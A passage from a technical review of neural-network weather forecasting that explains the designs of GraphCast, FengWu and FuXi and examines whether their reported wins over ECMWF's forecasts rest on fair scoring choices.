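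To and colleagues conclude that neither invention was crucial and that the success came from the transformer and its shifted windows. Their results support this well for the bias but less well for the third dimension, because the two-dimensional network ended with a slightly higher loss in the main comparison despite having more parameters. They concede that the original design might do much better with the right training settings, which they lacked the resources to search for.

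The two-dimensional network that To and colleagues tested still received all five variables at all 13 levels, so the experiment does not show how much Pangu-Weather gained from its more complete description of the atmosphere, which Keisler had also considered essential. They suggest that putting a whole column of air into one token may even help, because the network can then relate all levels at once, whereas a three-dimensional window spans only two layers of blocks.

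## GraphCast: message passing on a global mesh

Google DeepMind released GraphCast in December 2022, a month after the Pangu-Weather preprint. It puts the whole column of air above a point into one list of numbers, a treatment of height that To and colleagues later thought might even be an advantage. Horizontally, it uses a graph network like Keisler's, but on a much finer mesh and with links of very different lengths. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, the version of the GraphCast paper published in *Science* a year later, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report lower errors than HRES on about 90% of the combinations of variable, level and lead time they scored.

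### One six-hour step

GraphCast starts from two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, which together show how the weather has been changing. Each state has 227 values at every point of the 0.25-degree grid, for a total of 454 per point. Another 20 values per point describe the sunlight, time of day and season at the previous, current and next steps, as well as the point's position, its ground height and whether it is land or sea.

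A small neural network turns these 474 numbers into 512 at each of the 1,038,240 grid points. The encoder then moves the data to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, about 120 km apart. Each node receives messages from the grid points within roughly 80 km, about 40 on average, and ends up with its own 512 numbers.

The processor runs 16 rounds of message passing on the mesh. The formula is the one given earlier for graph networks, except that each round also updates the edges:

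$$m_{j\to i} = \phi_e\,(e_{ij},\,h_i,\,h_j), \qquad e_{ij} \leftarrow e_{ij} + m_{j\to i}, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \phi_v\Bigl(h_i,\ \sum_j m_{j\to i}\Bigr)$$

As before, $h$ stands for the numbers at a node and $e$ for those on an edge. The edge numbers initially encode the edge's length and direction. Each new message is added to $e_{ij}$, so the edge accumulates its past messages. Each of the 16 rounds has its own pair of small networks, $\phi_e$ and $\phi_v$.

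The decoder returns to the grid. Every grid point lies inside one triangle of the mesh, and it receives messages from the three nodes at the corners. A last small network combines them with the point's own encoded input to produce 227 numbers, one for each variable and level. The program scales these and adds them to the latest state:

$$\hat x_{t+6\,\mathrm{h}} = x_t + \sigma\,\hat y$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's output and $\sigma$ the typical six-hour change of the variable in question. If temperature at some level typically changes by 2 °C in six hours, an output of −0.5 means cooling by 1 °C. As in Keisler's model, adding the change to the latest state preserves detail that the mesh could not carry, since it holds only about 21 million numbers, less than a tenth of what a single state contains.

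The new prediction and the state before it then become the two inputs for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one tensor processing unit (TPU), a Google chip designed for neural networks.

### The multi-mesh

GraphCast's mesh starts as an icosahedron, with 12 nodes and 20 triangular faces. Lam and colleagues refined it six times, each time splitting every triangle into four and pushing the new nodes out to the surface of the sphere. Keisler's mesh also came from an icosahedron, but he kept only the links between nearest neighbours. Lam and colleagues also kept the edges of every coarser mesh and called the result a multi-mesh. The lengths in the table are approximate.

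| Refinements | Nodes | Edges | Edge length (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 30 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 42 | 120 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 162 | 480 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 642 | 1,920 | 960 |
| 4 | 2,562 | 7,680 | 480 |
| 5 | 10,242 | 30,720 | 240 |
| 6 | 40,962 | 122,880 | 120 |
| Multi-mesh | 40,962 | 163,830 | 120 to 7,100 |

The longer edges need no extra nodes, because the nodes of each coarse mesh are also nodes of the finer ones. Three quarters of the nodes have only the shortest edges, which connect them to their six or so nearest neighbours. The 12 original corners have edges of all seven lengths and work rather like hub airports. In each round, messages travel along edges of every length at once.

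On the finest mesh alone, information could travel only about 1,900 km in the 16 rounds (16 × 120 km), less than the 3,000 km in Keisler's coarser model. The long edges let any node influence any other within 15 of the 16 rounds. Each refinement places its new nodes halfway along existing edges, next to nodes of the coarser mesh, so every node is at most six edges from one of the 12 corners. Any two corners are at most three edges apart, and reaching the destination takes at most six more. With short edges alone, connecting the most distant nodes would take well over a hundred rounds. The long edges increase the total number of edges by only a third.

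Lam and colleagues tested the idea by training a version with the same nodes but only the shortest edges. The full multi-mesh gave lower errors for all variables, except at 50 hPa beyond day 5. It helped most with geopotential and sea-level pressure in the first five days, and without it GraphCast would not have beaten HRES on geopotential at those lead times. These variables may have gained the most because some pressure waves move at nearly the speed of sound and can cover more than 6,000 km in six hours. A strong jet stream carries air about 1,100 km in the same period, which is well within the reach of the short edges.

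The evenly spaced mesh nodes also avoid the crowding of a latitude-longitude grid near the poles. On the 0.25-degree grid, neighbouring points in a row are 28 km apart at the equator but only about 120 m apart in the row next to the pole. GraphCast uses this grid only in the encoder and decoder. The 16 rounds of message passing in between run on a mesh with about one node for every 25 grid points, where edges of a given type are nearly the same length in the Arctic as in the tropics.

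### A squared error with unequal weights

GraphCast's training loss is a weighted mean squared error. For a forecast of $T$ steps on a grid of $G$ points, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\;\sum_{j=1}^{227} a_i\,s_j\,w_j\,\bigl(\hat x^{\,\tau}_{i,j}-x^{\,\tau}_{i,j}\bigr)^2$$

averaged over the 32 training examples that the computers process for each adjustment of the parameters. The factor $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell, as in the RMSE formula used for scoring. The factor $s_j$ is one over the variance of the six-hour changes in variable $j$, much like the scaling that had worked best for Keisler.

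The last factor, $w_j$, reflects what the developers considered important. For the six variables at pressure levels, it is proportional to the pressure:

$$w(k) = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{37} p_l}$$

The 37 pressures add up to 15,548 hPa, so the 1,000 hPa level gets 6.4% of a variable's weight, the 500 hPa level 3.2% and the 50 hPa level 0.32%. Among the surface variables, temperature at 2 m has a weight of 1, the same as an upper-air variable's total across all 37 levels. Sea-level pressure, rainfall and the two wind components at 10 m each have a weight of 0.1.

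Christopher Subich of Environment and Climate Change Canada, who later retrained GraphCast to work with Canadian analyses, found this scheme unsatisfying because it ignores how far apart the levels are (Subich 2024, *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*). Duplicating a level would add no information but would double that level's influence on the loss. The levels are closest together near the ground, and the seven from 850 hPa down receive 42% of the weight. The 1 hPa level receives 0.0064%, so little that he thinks it would make more sense to drop it and have a smaller model.

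Subich derived other weights from the model's behaviour. He altered the starting state slightly at one level at a time and measured how much the forecast changed over the following days. The weights roughly followed the thickness of the layer each level represents, with some extra weight at the very top and bottom. They gave the upper levels much more influence than the original formula does.

### From one step to twelve

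Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast in two phases. In the first, it predicted a single six-hour step, over 300,000 parameter updates. In the second, it trained on rollouts of two steps, then three, and so on up to twelve, with 1,000 updates at each length. Twelve steps cover three days, the same as Keisler's longest rollout. The second phase had only 11,000 updates, but it accounts for about a fifth of all the forecast steps computed in training because each update involved several steps. Its adjustments to the parameters were more than 3,000 times smaller than the largest in the first phase.

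The whole run took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, equivalent to about two and a half years on a single chip. Memory was a problem, as it had been for Keisler. Subich found that a straightforward program needed more than 40 GB even for one step. Google DeepMind hadn't released its training code, so he wrote his own, which saved memory in the same way as Keisler's.

Lam and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast trained on rollouts of different lengths. Those trained on shorter rollouts tended to do better at short lead times and worse at long ones. The researchers suggest combining several versions and using each at the lead times where it is most accurate.

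Subich's retraining gives an outside check on this. He saved his model after each stage and tested each version on forecasts for 2023 that started from Canadian analyses and were scored against them. The table gives their Z500 errors in m²/s².

| Longest rollout so far | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 52.7 | 339.0 | 832.4 |
| 1 day | 50.8 | 320.8 | 810.7 |
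| 2 days | 50.7 | 314.4 | 792.6 |
| 3 days | 50.9 | 310.5 | 779.3 |

Training on longer rollouts lowered the five-day error by 8% but had much less effect on the one-day error, which rose slightly in the last stage. Each version continued from the one before, so the later ones also had more training in total, which could explain part of the gain. But when Subich went from one step to two, the loss over 12 hours fell by only 0.5% while the loss over three days fell by 5%, which suggests that the length of the rollout itself mattered. In the simple error model used earlier for the WeatherBench network, the error per step hardly changed, but the factor by which errors grow became smaller.

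Subich cautions that the network may have improved by learning to correct errors that would otherwise build up, or by learning to smooth away small features that it can't place correctly. He found clear signs of smoothing, especially after the three-day stage. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that training on more steps makes GraphCast's long-range forecasts blurrier.

### Training on more recent years

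A machine-learning model can be retrained as new weather data arrive. To measure how much this helps, Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested all four on 2021. The version trained only through 2017 was still competitive with HRES, but adding more recent years improved the Z500 forecasts. The researchers speculate that the newer data let the model capture recent weather trends.

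Subich notes that the experiment can't show why the newer data helped, because each version had a longer training set than the one before. Recent years may be more useful because the observing system has improved, so ERA5 follows the atmosphere more closely and the physical model fills fewer gaps. Recent years may also reflect current conditions that GraphCast doesn't receive as input, such as ocean temperatures, sea ice and the composition of the air.

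As a control for his Canadian model, Subich trained the published GraphCast further, using only ERA5 data from July 2019 to December 2021 and his new level weights. In tests on 2023, after the two-day stage, its Z500 error was 9% lower than the original model's at one day and 2.5% lower at five days, but 5% higher at ten. The retrained model did much better on the years used for retraining than on later ones, so part of the apparent gain came from memorization. That is surprising because the network has 36.7 million parameters, too few to store even one of its training states at full precision. Subich suspects that smoothing made memorization easier, because smooth maps contain less information.

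The retrained model did not improve on the original in tests on the years just before mid-2019. If the extra training had made GraphCast better in general, it should have improved those forecasts too. Subich takes this as weak evidence that the better observations of recent years helped, since the earlier analyses lack them. The model may equally have adapted to recent ocean and climate conditions. So recent data probably helps, but only slightly at five days, and retraining on just two and a half years can make long forecasts worse.

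### How the 1,380 targets break down

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on two forecasts a day throughout 2018. They scored each system against its own analyses and chose start times at which both systems' starting conditions used observations from equally far past the start time. They scored 69 of the 227 values that GraphCast predicts at each grid point. Of these, 65 are temperature, geopotential, humidity and two wind components at 13 levels. The other four are surface variables, namely temperature at 2 m, two wind components at 10 m and sea-level pressure. They left out rainfall and vertical wind speed. The 69 values at 20 lead times, every 12 hours up to ten days, make 1,380 targets.

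| Levels included | Targets | GraphCast significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| All 13, plus the surface | 1,380 | 89.9% |
| Without 50 hPa | 1,280 | 96.9% |
| Without 50 and 100 hPa | 1,180 | 99.7% |

GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of all targets, and nearly all of these differences were statistically significant. Its Z500 error was about 7 to 14% lower across all the lead times scored. Pangu-Weather's reported advantage over the IFS at five days was 11%, though Bi and colleagues scored both systems against ERA5.

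The percentages in the table show that the result depends sharply on height. Each pressure level accounts for 100 targets. GraphCast was significantly better on about 1,240 of all 1,380 targets and on about 1,240 of the 1,280 that remain without the 50 hPa level, so it was significantly better on at most one or two of the 100 targets at 50 hPa. At 100 hPa, it was significantly better on roughly 64 of 100. At all lower levels and the surface combined, it was significantly better on all but three or four of 1,180.

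The 50 hPa level, about 20 km up, is in the stratosphere, as is the 100 hPa level, about 16 km up, except near the tropics. Lam and colleagues point out that the regions where HRES did better had the lowest weights in the training loss. An error at 50 hPa counts a tenth as much as one at 500 hPa that is equally large relative to the usual six-hour change, so reducing it lowered the loss very little. The low weights plausibly explain the weakness, but Lam and colleagues did not test this by training a version with different weights, and they describe the reasons as poorly understood. Subich's control model, which gave the upper levels heavier weights, had a noticeably lower geopotential error at 1 hPa. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because that model also had extra training. HRES also did better in some polar regions and over high ground at short lead times.

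For most users, a loss at 50 hPa matters little, because nearly all weather happens below it. But the headline share of wins depends on the choice of levels. The 13 levels come from WeatherBench and stop at 50 hPa, while GraphCast predicts eight more above that. If Lam and colleagues had scored all 37 levels, the share could have been quite different. The 1,380 targets are also far from independent. A forecast that is good at 500 hPa after five days will usually be good at 600 hPa after five and a half, so the count is a better measure of how widely the advantage holds than of how many separate tests GraphCast passed. The count also gives equal weight to a win by 1% and a win by 14%.

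### What changed after the first preprint

In the preprint of December 2022, Lam and colleagues claimed a lower error than HRES on 90.0% of 2,760 targets. They used the same 69 pairs of variable and level, but at 40 lead times, one every six hours. In the revision of August 2023, they scored only every 12 hours, which halved the number of targets but barely changed the share, at 90.3%. GraphCast's forecasts start at 06:00 or 18:00 UTC, so with 12-hour steps they are also always for one of those two hours. Dropping the other lead times lost little information, because a model's error at 18 hours is close to the average of its errors at 12 and 24.

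The revised abstract also describes the advantage as significant and adds tests of severe weather: tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and extreme temperatures. In another abstract, on Google DeepMind's website, Lam and colleagues call GraphCast "significantly more accurate" than HRES and give the figure as 89.3% of 2,760. These figures differ too little to affect the conclusion.

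In Google DeepMind's November 2023 announcement, Lam and colleagues call GraphCast the most accurate ten-day global forecasting system in the world. The scorecard supports a narrower claim, because it compares GraphCast only with HRES and not with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. Lam and colleagues also describe the 99.7% as the result for the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. That is roughly right, though several of the levels included are in the stratosphere near the poles.

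### The comparison with Pangu-Weather

Lam and colleagues also compared GraphCast's scores with those that Bi and colleagues had published for Pangu-Weather. The comparison covered 252 targets, equivalent to nine fields at 28 lead times, one every six hours for a week. GraphCast had the lower error on all but two of them, or 99.2%. This figure is the same in the first preprint, the revision and the *Science* article.

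Pangu-Weather beat GraphCast only on Z500 at 6 and 12 hours. GraphCast's training on long rollouts helps least at these lead times and may even do harm. Pangu-Weather uses a network trained only to predict six hours ahead, running it once for the 6-hour forecast and twice for the 12-hour forecast.

GraphCast has only about a seventh as many parameters as Pangu-Weather's four networks combined, so its advantage does not come from a larger network. But it starts from two atmospheric states instead of one, has 37 pressure levels instead of 13, and was trained on rollouts of up to three days, while Bi and colleagues trained each of their networks on single predictions. GraphCast was also trained to minimize squared error, which is closer to the RMSE used to compare the models than the absolute error Pangu-Weather was trained to minimize.

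## FengWu and FuXi: forecasts aimed at longer lead times

Training GraphCast on longer rollouts improved its forecasts for the second week but took more memory and did little for the first day. Two Chinese teams looked for ways to avoid these drawbacks. In *FengWu*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) trained one network partly on its own stored predictions. In *FuXi*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained three networks and ran them one after another. Both teams reported useful forecasts of Z500 more than ten days ahead.

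### A separate encoder for each kind of variable

FengWu, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, predicts 189 values at each point of the 0.25-degree grid: geopotential, relative humidity, temperature and two wind components at each of 37 levels, plus four surface variables. Like GraphCast, it forecasts in six-hour steps.

FengWu splits the data into six groups, one for the surface and one for each upper-air variable, whereas GraphCast merges all the values above a point into one list at the start. The groups are called modalities, a term from networks that combine pictures, sound and text. Each group has its own encoder, a small transformer that condenses its maps. Another transformer combines the six condensed sets and models how they affect one another, for example how the wind responds to geopotential. Six decoders turn the result back into maps for the next time step.

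### A loss that sets its own weights

Lam and colleagues had chosen by hand how much each variable and level should count in GraphCast's loss. Chen and colleagues considered this laborious and unlikely to find the best weights, so they let the network learn them. For every variable at every grid point, FengWu produces two numbers: a predicted value $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error to expect. Training treats the ERA5 value $x$ as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and adjusts the parameters to make the ERA5 values as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

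$$-\ln p(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The first term divides the squared error by the variance, so a given error counts less where large errors are normal. Without the second term, the network could lower the loss just by raising every variance. The sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the actual mean squared error.

Suppose the network's typical error is 1 °C at one level and 3 °C at another, and it has learned variances of 1 and 9. An error of 3 °C then adds 4.5 to the first term at the first level but only 0.5 at the second.

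Once the variances match the real errors, the average loss for each variable is half the logarithm of its mean squared error, plus a constant. Cutting that error by 10% therefore lowers the loss by about 0.05 for any variable at any level, whereas GraphCast's loss gives the upper levels little weight.

Chen and colleagues call the variance "homoscedastic", which normally means that it is the same for every input, but in their equations the network computes it from each state of the atmosphere. They scored only the predicted values, so it is unclear how realistic the variances are. The best possible $\mu$ is still the average of all likely outcomes, so this loss does not prevent blurring.

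### The replay buffer

To expose FengWu to its own errors during training, Chen and colleagues replaced GraphCast's long rollouts with a replay buffer, an idea from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The buffer is a store of earlier predictions that serve as inputs later in training. A few training steps might look like this:

| Training step | Input | Compared with | Added to the buffer |
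|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5, 3 March 1994, 00:00 | ERA5, 06:00 | Prediction A for 06:00 |
| 2 | Prediction A | ERA5, 12:00 | Prediction B for 12:00 |
| 3 | ERA5, 20 July 2001, 12:00 | ERA5, 18:00 | Prediction C for 18:00 |
| 4 | Prediction B | ERA5, 3 March 1994, 18:00 | Prediction D for 18:00 |

Prediction D is three steps away from ERA5, although the computer never ran more than one step at a time. Once the buffer is full, each new prediction replaces an old one. As in a long rollout, a network that magnifies the errors in its input gets a higher loss.

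Training with the buffer saves memory because each update needs the intermediate results of only one step instead of up to twelve. The buffer sits in the computer's ordinary memory, not on the graphics processors. One stored state takes about 0.8 GB at standard precision.

The buffer also sets no fixed limit on how many steps a stored prediction can be from ERA5, but predictions many steps away may be rare. If a share $p$ of the inputs comes from ERA5 and the rest are drawn at random from the buffer, the share of stored predictions more than $k$ steps from ERA5 settles at $(1-p)^k$. For twelve steps, that share is only 0.02% if $p$ is one half, but 28% if $p$ is one tenth. Chen and colleagues do not report the value of $p$ they used.

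The method also has a drawback. When a model is trained on a rollout, gradient descent can adjust the first step to improve later ones. Stored predictions are fixed, so FengWu learns to handle flawed inputs but not to produce outputs that improve later steps.

Chen and colleagues trained a version of FengWu without the buffer, and its forecasts became much worse as lead time increased. This shows that the buffer is far better than training on single steps alone, but they did not compare it with long rollouts. They published no such test for the separate encoders or the learned weights, so how much those two ideas contributed is unknown. Training took 17 days on 32 graphics processors, which they estimated was between half and two thirds of GraphCast's computing time.

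### FengWu against GraphCast

The FengWu team released its results on 6 April 2023. The team tested the model on hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) for 2018, starting them from ERA5 data at midnight and noon and scoring them against ERA5. The GraphCast scores are for the version in the December 2022 preprint, because the revised paper did not yet exist.

FengWu was more accurate than GraphCast on 80% of 880 combinations of variable, level and lead time. With 40 lead times, one every six hours for ten days, 880 combinations imply 22 fields, about a third of the 69 that Lam and colleagues had scored. The two models were about equal up to day 5, except on temperature at 2 m, and FengWu's advantage grew after that. At ten days its Z500 error was 651 m²/s² (66 m), 11% lower than GraphCast's 733 m²/s² (75 m). Its ACC for Z500 stayed above 0.6 until 10.75 days, which Chen and colleagues describe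 as a first for an AI-based model.

They acknowledge that starting from ERA5 gives their model an advantage over HRES, but they consider the comparison with GraphCast fair because both models start from ERA5.

### FuXi's chain of three networks

FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, followed in June 2023. Chen, Zhong and colleagues took up Lam and colleagues' suggestion to use different versions of a model at different lead times, and extended the forecast to 15 days.

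All three networks have the same design. The input is two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, each with five variables at 13 levels and five at the surface, including rain. The network condenses each block of four by four grid points, at both times, into 1,536 numbers. These pass through 48 layers of windowed attention, a newer version of the type used in Pangu-Weather. *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Ling, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) puts the model's size at about 1.56 billion parameters, some 40 times as many as GraphCast. The layer dimensions suggest a similar number.

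The team first trained a base network to predict one six-hour step. They then trained three specialized versions in turn:

- FuXi-Short covers days 0 to 5. Its training used rollouts that grew from 2 to 12 steps, as GraphCast's had.
- FuXi-Medium covers days 5 to 10. It began with FuXi-Short's parameters and learned to continue from that network's five-day forecasts.
- FuXi-Long covers days 10 to 15 and continues from FuXi-Medium's output.

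Running FuXi-Short for 20 steps to create every training example for FuXi-Medium would have been too slow and taken too much memory, so the team ran it once for the years 2012 to 2017 and saved the five-day forecasts on disk. Like FengWu's buffer, this lets a network train on inputs that contain forecast errors without recomputing them, but FuXi's inputs all have the same lead time and come from a fully trained network.

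FuXi's networks produce each map from the two before it, so the forecast is one continuous sequence, whereas Pangu-Weather's four networks sometimes go back to an earlier state. Training FuXi's base network took about 30 hours on eight graphics processors, and each specialized version took about two days. The total was roughly a ninth of the processor time that FengWu needed.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested the chain by running FuXi-Short alone for all 15 days. It matched the full chain for about a week and then fell well behind. However, the later networks had extra training as well as a narrower task, and the team did not test a single network with the same total amount of training.

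### How firm the ten-day claim is

The two teams tested their models in nearly the same way. Both ran forecasts for 2018, started them from ERA5 data at midnight and noon, and took normal values from ERA5 for 1993 to 2016. The table shows the lead times at which they found the ACC falls to 0.6.

| Forecast | Z500 (days) | Temperature at 2 m (days) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 9.25 | 10 |
| GraphCast | 9.5 | 10 |
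| FuXi | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| FengWu | 10.75 | 11.5 |

FengWu and FuXi differ on Z500 by a single six-hour step. The temperature figures are less reliable because HRES forecasts and the published GraphCast scores both end at day 10. The "10 days" listed for them probably means only that both were still above 0.6 at that point. In that case, FuXi's apparent gain of 4.5 days is too large.

The size of the Z500 gain depends on the baseline. In *Fengwu*, a presentation from the Shanghai laboratory, Bai and Zhang describe a gain of 2.25 days, from 8.5 to 10.75. The gain is 1.5 days when measured from the FuXi team's figure for HRES. ACC also depends on how the normal values are calculated, and Chen, Han and colleagues warn that using hourly instead of daily averages can change it considerably.

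The choice of 0.6 as the ACC threshold matters even more for the comparison with GraphCast. With a threshold of 0.8, which Bauer and colleagues treat as high accuracy, FuXi's lead over GraphCast would almost disappear. An ACC of 0.8 corresponds to a Z500 error of roughly 500 m²/s², which Pangu-Weather reached at day 7, and FuXi and GraphCast were about equally accurate up to that day. FengWu and GraphCast were about equally accurate up to day 5. Most of the extra lead time comes late in the forecast, when little skill remains. FengWu's ten-day error of 651 m²/s² is only about 20% below the weekly average's error of 816 in the original WeatherBench, though the grids and test years differ.

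ECMWF's ensemble mean is a stricter test than HRES at this range. Its ACC typically falls to 0.6 at around day 10, so ECMWF could already make useful forecasts that far ahead. Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared FuXi with the ensemble mean on four variables and found FuXi better up to day 9 and slightly worse after that. If the ensemble mean was also better after day 9 on the ACC of Z500, its ACC was still above 0.6 at 10.5 days, when FuXi's fell to that level.

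Over the full 15 days, FuXi scored better than the ensemble mean in 163 of 240 comparisons on ACC but only 129 on RMSE. The team suspects that ACC favours FuXi because the normal values used in ACC come from ERA5, which FuXi was trained on. They call FuXi's overall performance "comparable" to the ensemble mean's, which fits these numbers.

In an independent test on 2020 data, Rasp and colleagues found that the advantage over the ensemble mean ended sooner. FuXi, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had lower errors than the ensemble mean only up to day 3 to 6, depending on the variable, and the ensemble mean was the most accurate after that. All forecasts were scored on a coarser common grid, which may account for part of the difference. FengWu was not in this test. The evidence supports the claim that single neural-network forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for longer than HRES did,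 but not the claim that they extended the range of ECMWF's whole system, which includes the ensemble.

### FengWu after the preprint

China's National Meteorological Center and the Hong Kong Observatory later began using FengWu, according to Bai and Zhang. Ling and colleagues, who include members of both the FengWu and FuXi teams, report that FengWu still outperformed HRES when both started from the same operational analysis, but they give no scores for that test. *Communications Earth & Environment* published a journal version of the FengWu paper in July 2025, with a title that extends the ten-day claim to operational forecasting.

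The laboratory also developed FengWu-GHR, which has a grid spacing of about 9 km. It trained the model first on ERA5 and then on the smaller archive of ECMWF's higher-resolution operational analyses. Ling and colleagues put the model's Z500 limit at 11 days, only a quarter of a day beyond the original FengWu's. *FengWu-W2S* (2024) describes a version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. By weeks 5 and 6, that version's forecasts were less accurate than simply using the long-term average in some regions, including coastal East Asia.

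*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) compared FengWu with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on 772 winter dates between 1979 and 2025. FengWu had the lowest wind and temperature errors at every lead time up to ten days. Its average temperature error over days 6 to 10 was 1.76 °C, against 2.17 °C for Pangu-Weather and 2.29 °C for GraphCast. But most of those winters fall within the models' training years, and the averages overweight the polar regions.

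Lassen and colleagues also examined the Northern Annular Mode, an index of how strongly the air circulates around the Arctic, at 50 to 100 hPa. They grouped the dates by the conditions that preceded them and checked whether each model reproduced the typical development of the index in each group. FengWu was the most accurate for the first three days, and Pangu-Weather was the most accurate from day 4 onward. FengWu's errors grew fastest and were the largest of the three models by day 10.

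## Whether the comparisons with ECMWF's forecast were fair, and what independent tests found

The developers ran nearly all the tests in which these networks beat ECMWF's forecast. They chose which ECMWF forecast to compare against, what starting state to give each system and what data to score the forecasts against, and several of these choices favoured the networks. The reported margins are typically around 10%, so even a few percent gained from these choices matters. When ECMWF ran Pangu-Weather from the same starting state as HRES in 2023, the network matched HRES beyond day 3 but no longer beat it. ECMWF's own machine-learning model has since beaten the IFS in daily operation.

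### The error at hour zero

When forecasts are scored against ERA5, HRES has an error at hour zero, as the operational IFS did in the first WeatherBench. HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs slightly from ERA5 because a newer version of the IFS produces it on a finer grid. A network that starts from ERA5 has no error at hour zero.

Write $f$ for the HRES forecast, $a$ for the operational analysis and $e$ for ERA5, all for the same moment. The measured error is

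$$f - e = (f - a) + (a - e)$$

If the two parts are unrelated, their squares add up:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{ERA5}} \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{own}}^2 + D^2}$$

where $D$ is the typical difference between the analyses. Suppose $D$ is 3 m for the height of the 500 hPa level (an invented figure). A one-day forecast with an error of 5 m against its own analysis would then have an error of 5.8 m against ERA5, which is 17% more. A five-day forecast with an error of 34 m would go up only to 34.1 m. Rasp and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores.

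This effect can't explain Pangu-Weather's lead on Z500 at five days, where its error was 296.7 m²/s² and the IFS's was 333.7. If the choice of reference data accounted for the whole gap, $D$ would have to be about 153 m²/s², as large as the IFS's error at three days. Two analyses of the same moment from the same centre should differ by much less than that.

The argument is weaker near the ground. Rasp and colleagues found that the handicap for temperature at 2 m persists at long lead times, probably because the two analyses differ systematically. Errors in this variable are also small. If the analyses differed by 0.7 °C (again an invented figure), a true error of 1.14 °C would appear as 1.34 °C, the three-day figure for the IFS in the Pangu-Weather preprint.

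Lam and colleagues avoided the problem in their GraphCast tests by giving HRES its own reference data. They collected the first time step of every HRES forecast into a dataset called HRES-fc0. To score a 12-hour forecast that started at 06:00, they compared it with the state from which the 18:00 forecast started. HRES then has no error at hour zero, just as GraphCast has none against ERA5. They did not use ECMWF's archived analysis because it includes an extra assimilation step for the land surface, which makes it slightly different from the state that HRES starts from. WeatherBench 2 uses the same reference data. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which describes a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, also scores each system against its own analysis.

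The drawback of this solution is that the two systems are no longer scored against the same data. HRES contains more fine detail than ERA5, and fine detail is hard to predict, so the task may have been slightly harder for HRES. Both systems can be scored against weather stations and other direct measurements, but these are unevenly spread, and a single station may not represent the grid cell around it.

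### Observations from after the start

An analysis also uses observations made after the moment it describes. ERA5 assimilates observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC and from 09:00 to 21:00. The operational analysis for HRES uses six-hour windows centred on each start time.

| Start time (UTC) | ERA5 window | Latest observation in ERA5 | Latest observation in HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
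| 00:00 | 21:00 to 09:00 | 9 hours after start | 3 hours after start |
| 06:00 | 21:00 to 09:00 | 3 hours after start | 3 hours after start |
| 12:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 9 hours after start | 3 hours after start |
| 18:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 3 hours after start | 3 hours after start |

A network that starts from ERA5 at midnight or noon benefits from six more hours of observations than HRES does. A forecast centre could not do this in practice, because it would have to wait until 09:00 to start its midnight forecast.

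The first six hours of such a run involve little forecasting. The ERA5 states for 00:00 and 06:00 come from the same window, so the 00:00 state already reflects observations made as late as 09:00, three hours after the time being predicted. As Rasp and colleagues explain, the network only has to imitate the 2016 IFS, which connects the two states. The step from 06:00 to 12:00 is harder because it crosses into the next window, and the network also has to predict how the new observations will change the state. This difference makes the networks' scores in WeatherBench 2 zigzag when plotted every six hours. GraphCast's published curves have no zigzag because they show only every second point.

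Lam and colleagues measured the effect of the extra observations and found that GraphCast was more accurate when it started at midnight or noon than at 06:00 or 18:00. The difference lasted to long lead times, and Rasp and colleagues put it at up to 5% of the RMSE. If Pangu-Weather benefited as much, the extra observations would account for nearly half of its 11% lead on Z500 at five days. Keisler had allowed for the same advantage by moving his model's error curve six hours earlier. His correction would cut Pangu-Weather's typical gain over the IFS from 10–15 hours to 4–9 hours.

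For the main GraphCast comparison, Lam and colleagues used only forecasts started at 06:00 and 18:00 and scored them every 12 hours, so that the starting states and the reference data all included observations up to three hours later. But HRES forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 end after 3.75 days, so from day 4 onward the team had to compare GraphCast with HRES forecasts from midnight and noon. HRES scores slightly better at those hours, though the difference shrinks with lead time and appears to settle below 2%. The remaining bias therefore favours HRES. For the comparison with Pangu-Weather, the team started GraphCast at midnight and noon, because the published Pangu-Weather scores were for those hours. Both networks then had the same extra observations, and the team left HRES out.

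### Which version of the IFS, and which year

ECMWF improves the IFS every year, so a network that beats "the IFS" has beaten only particular versions of it. According to the list in Lam and colleagues, tests on 2018 weather involve two versions, the one in use until early June of that year and its successor. ECMWF had replaced both by the time the Pangu-Weather preprint appeared in November 2022. At the usual pace, four years of improvements to the IFS would nearly equal Pangu-Weather's reported lead.

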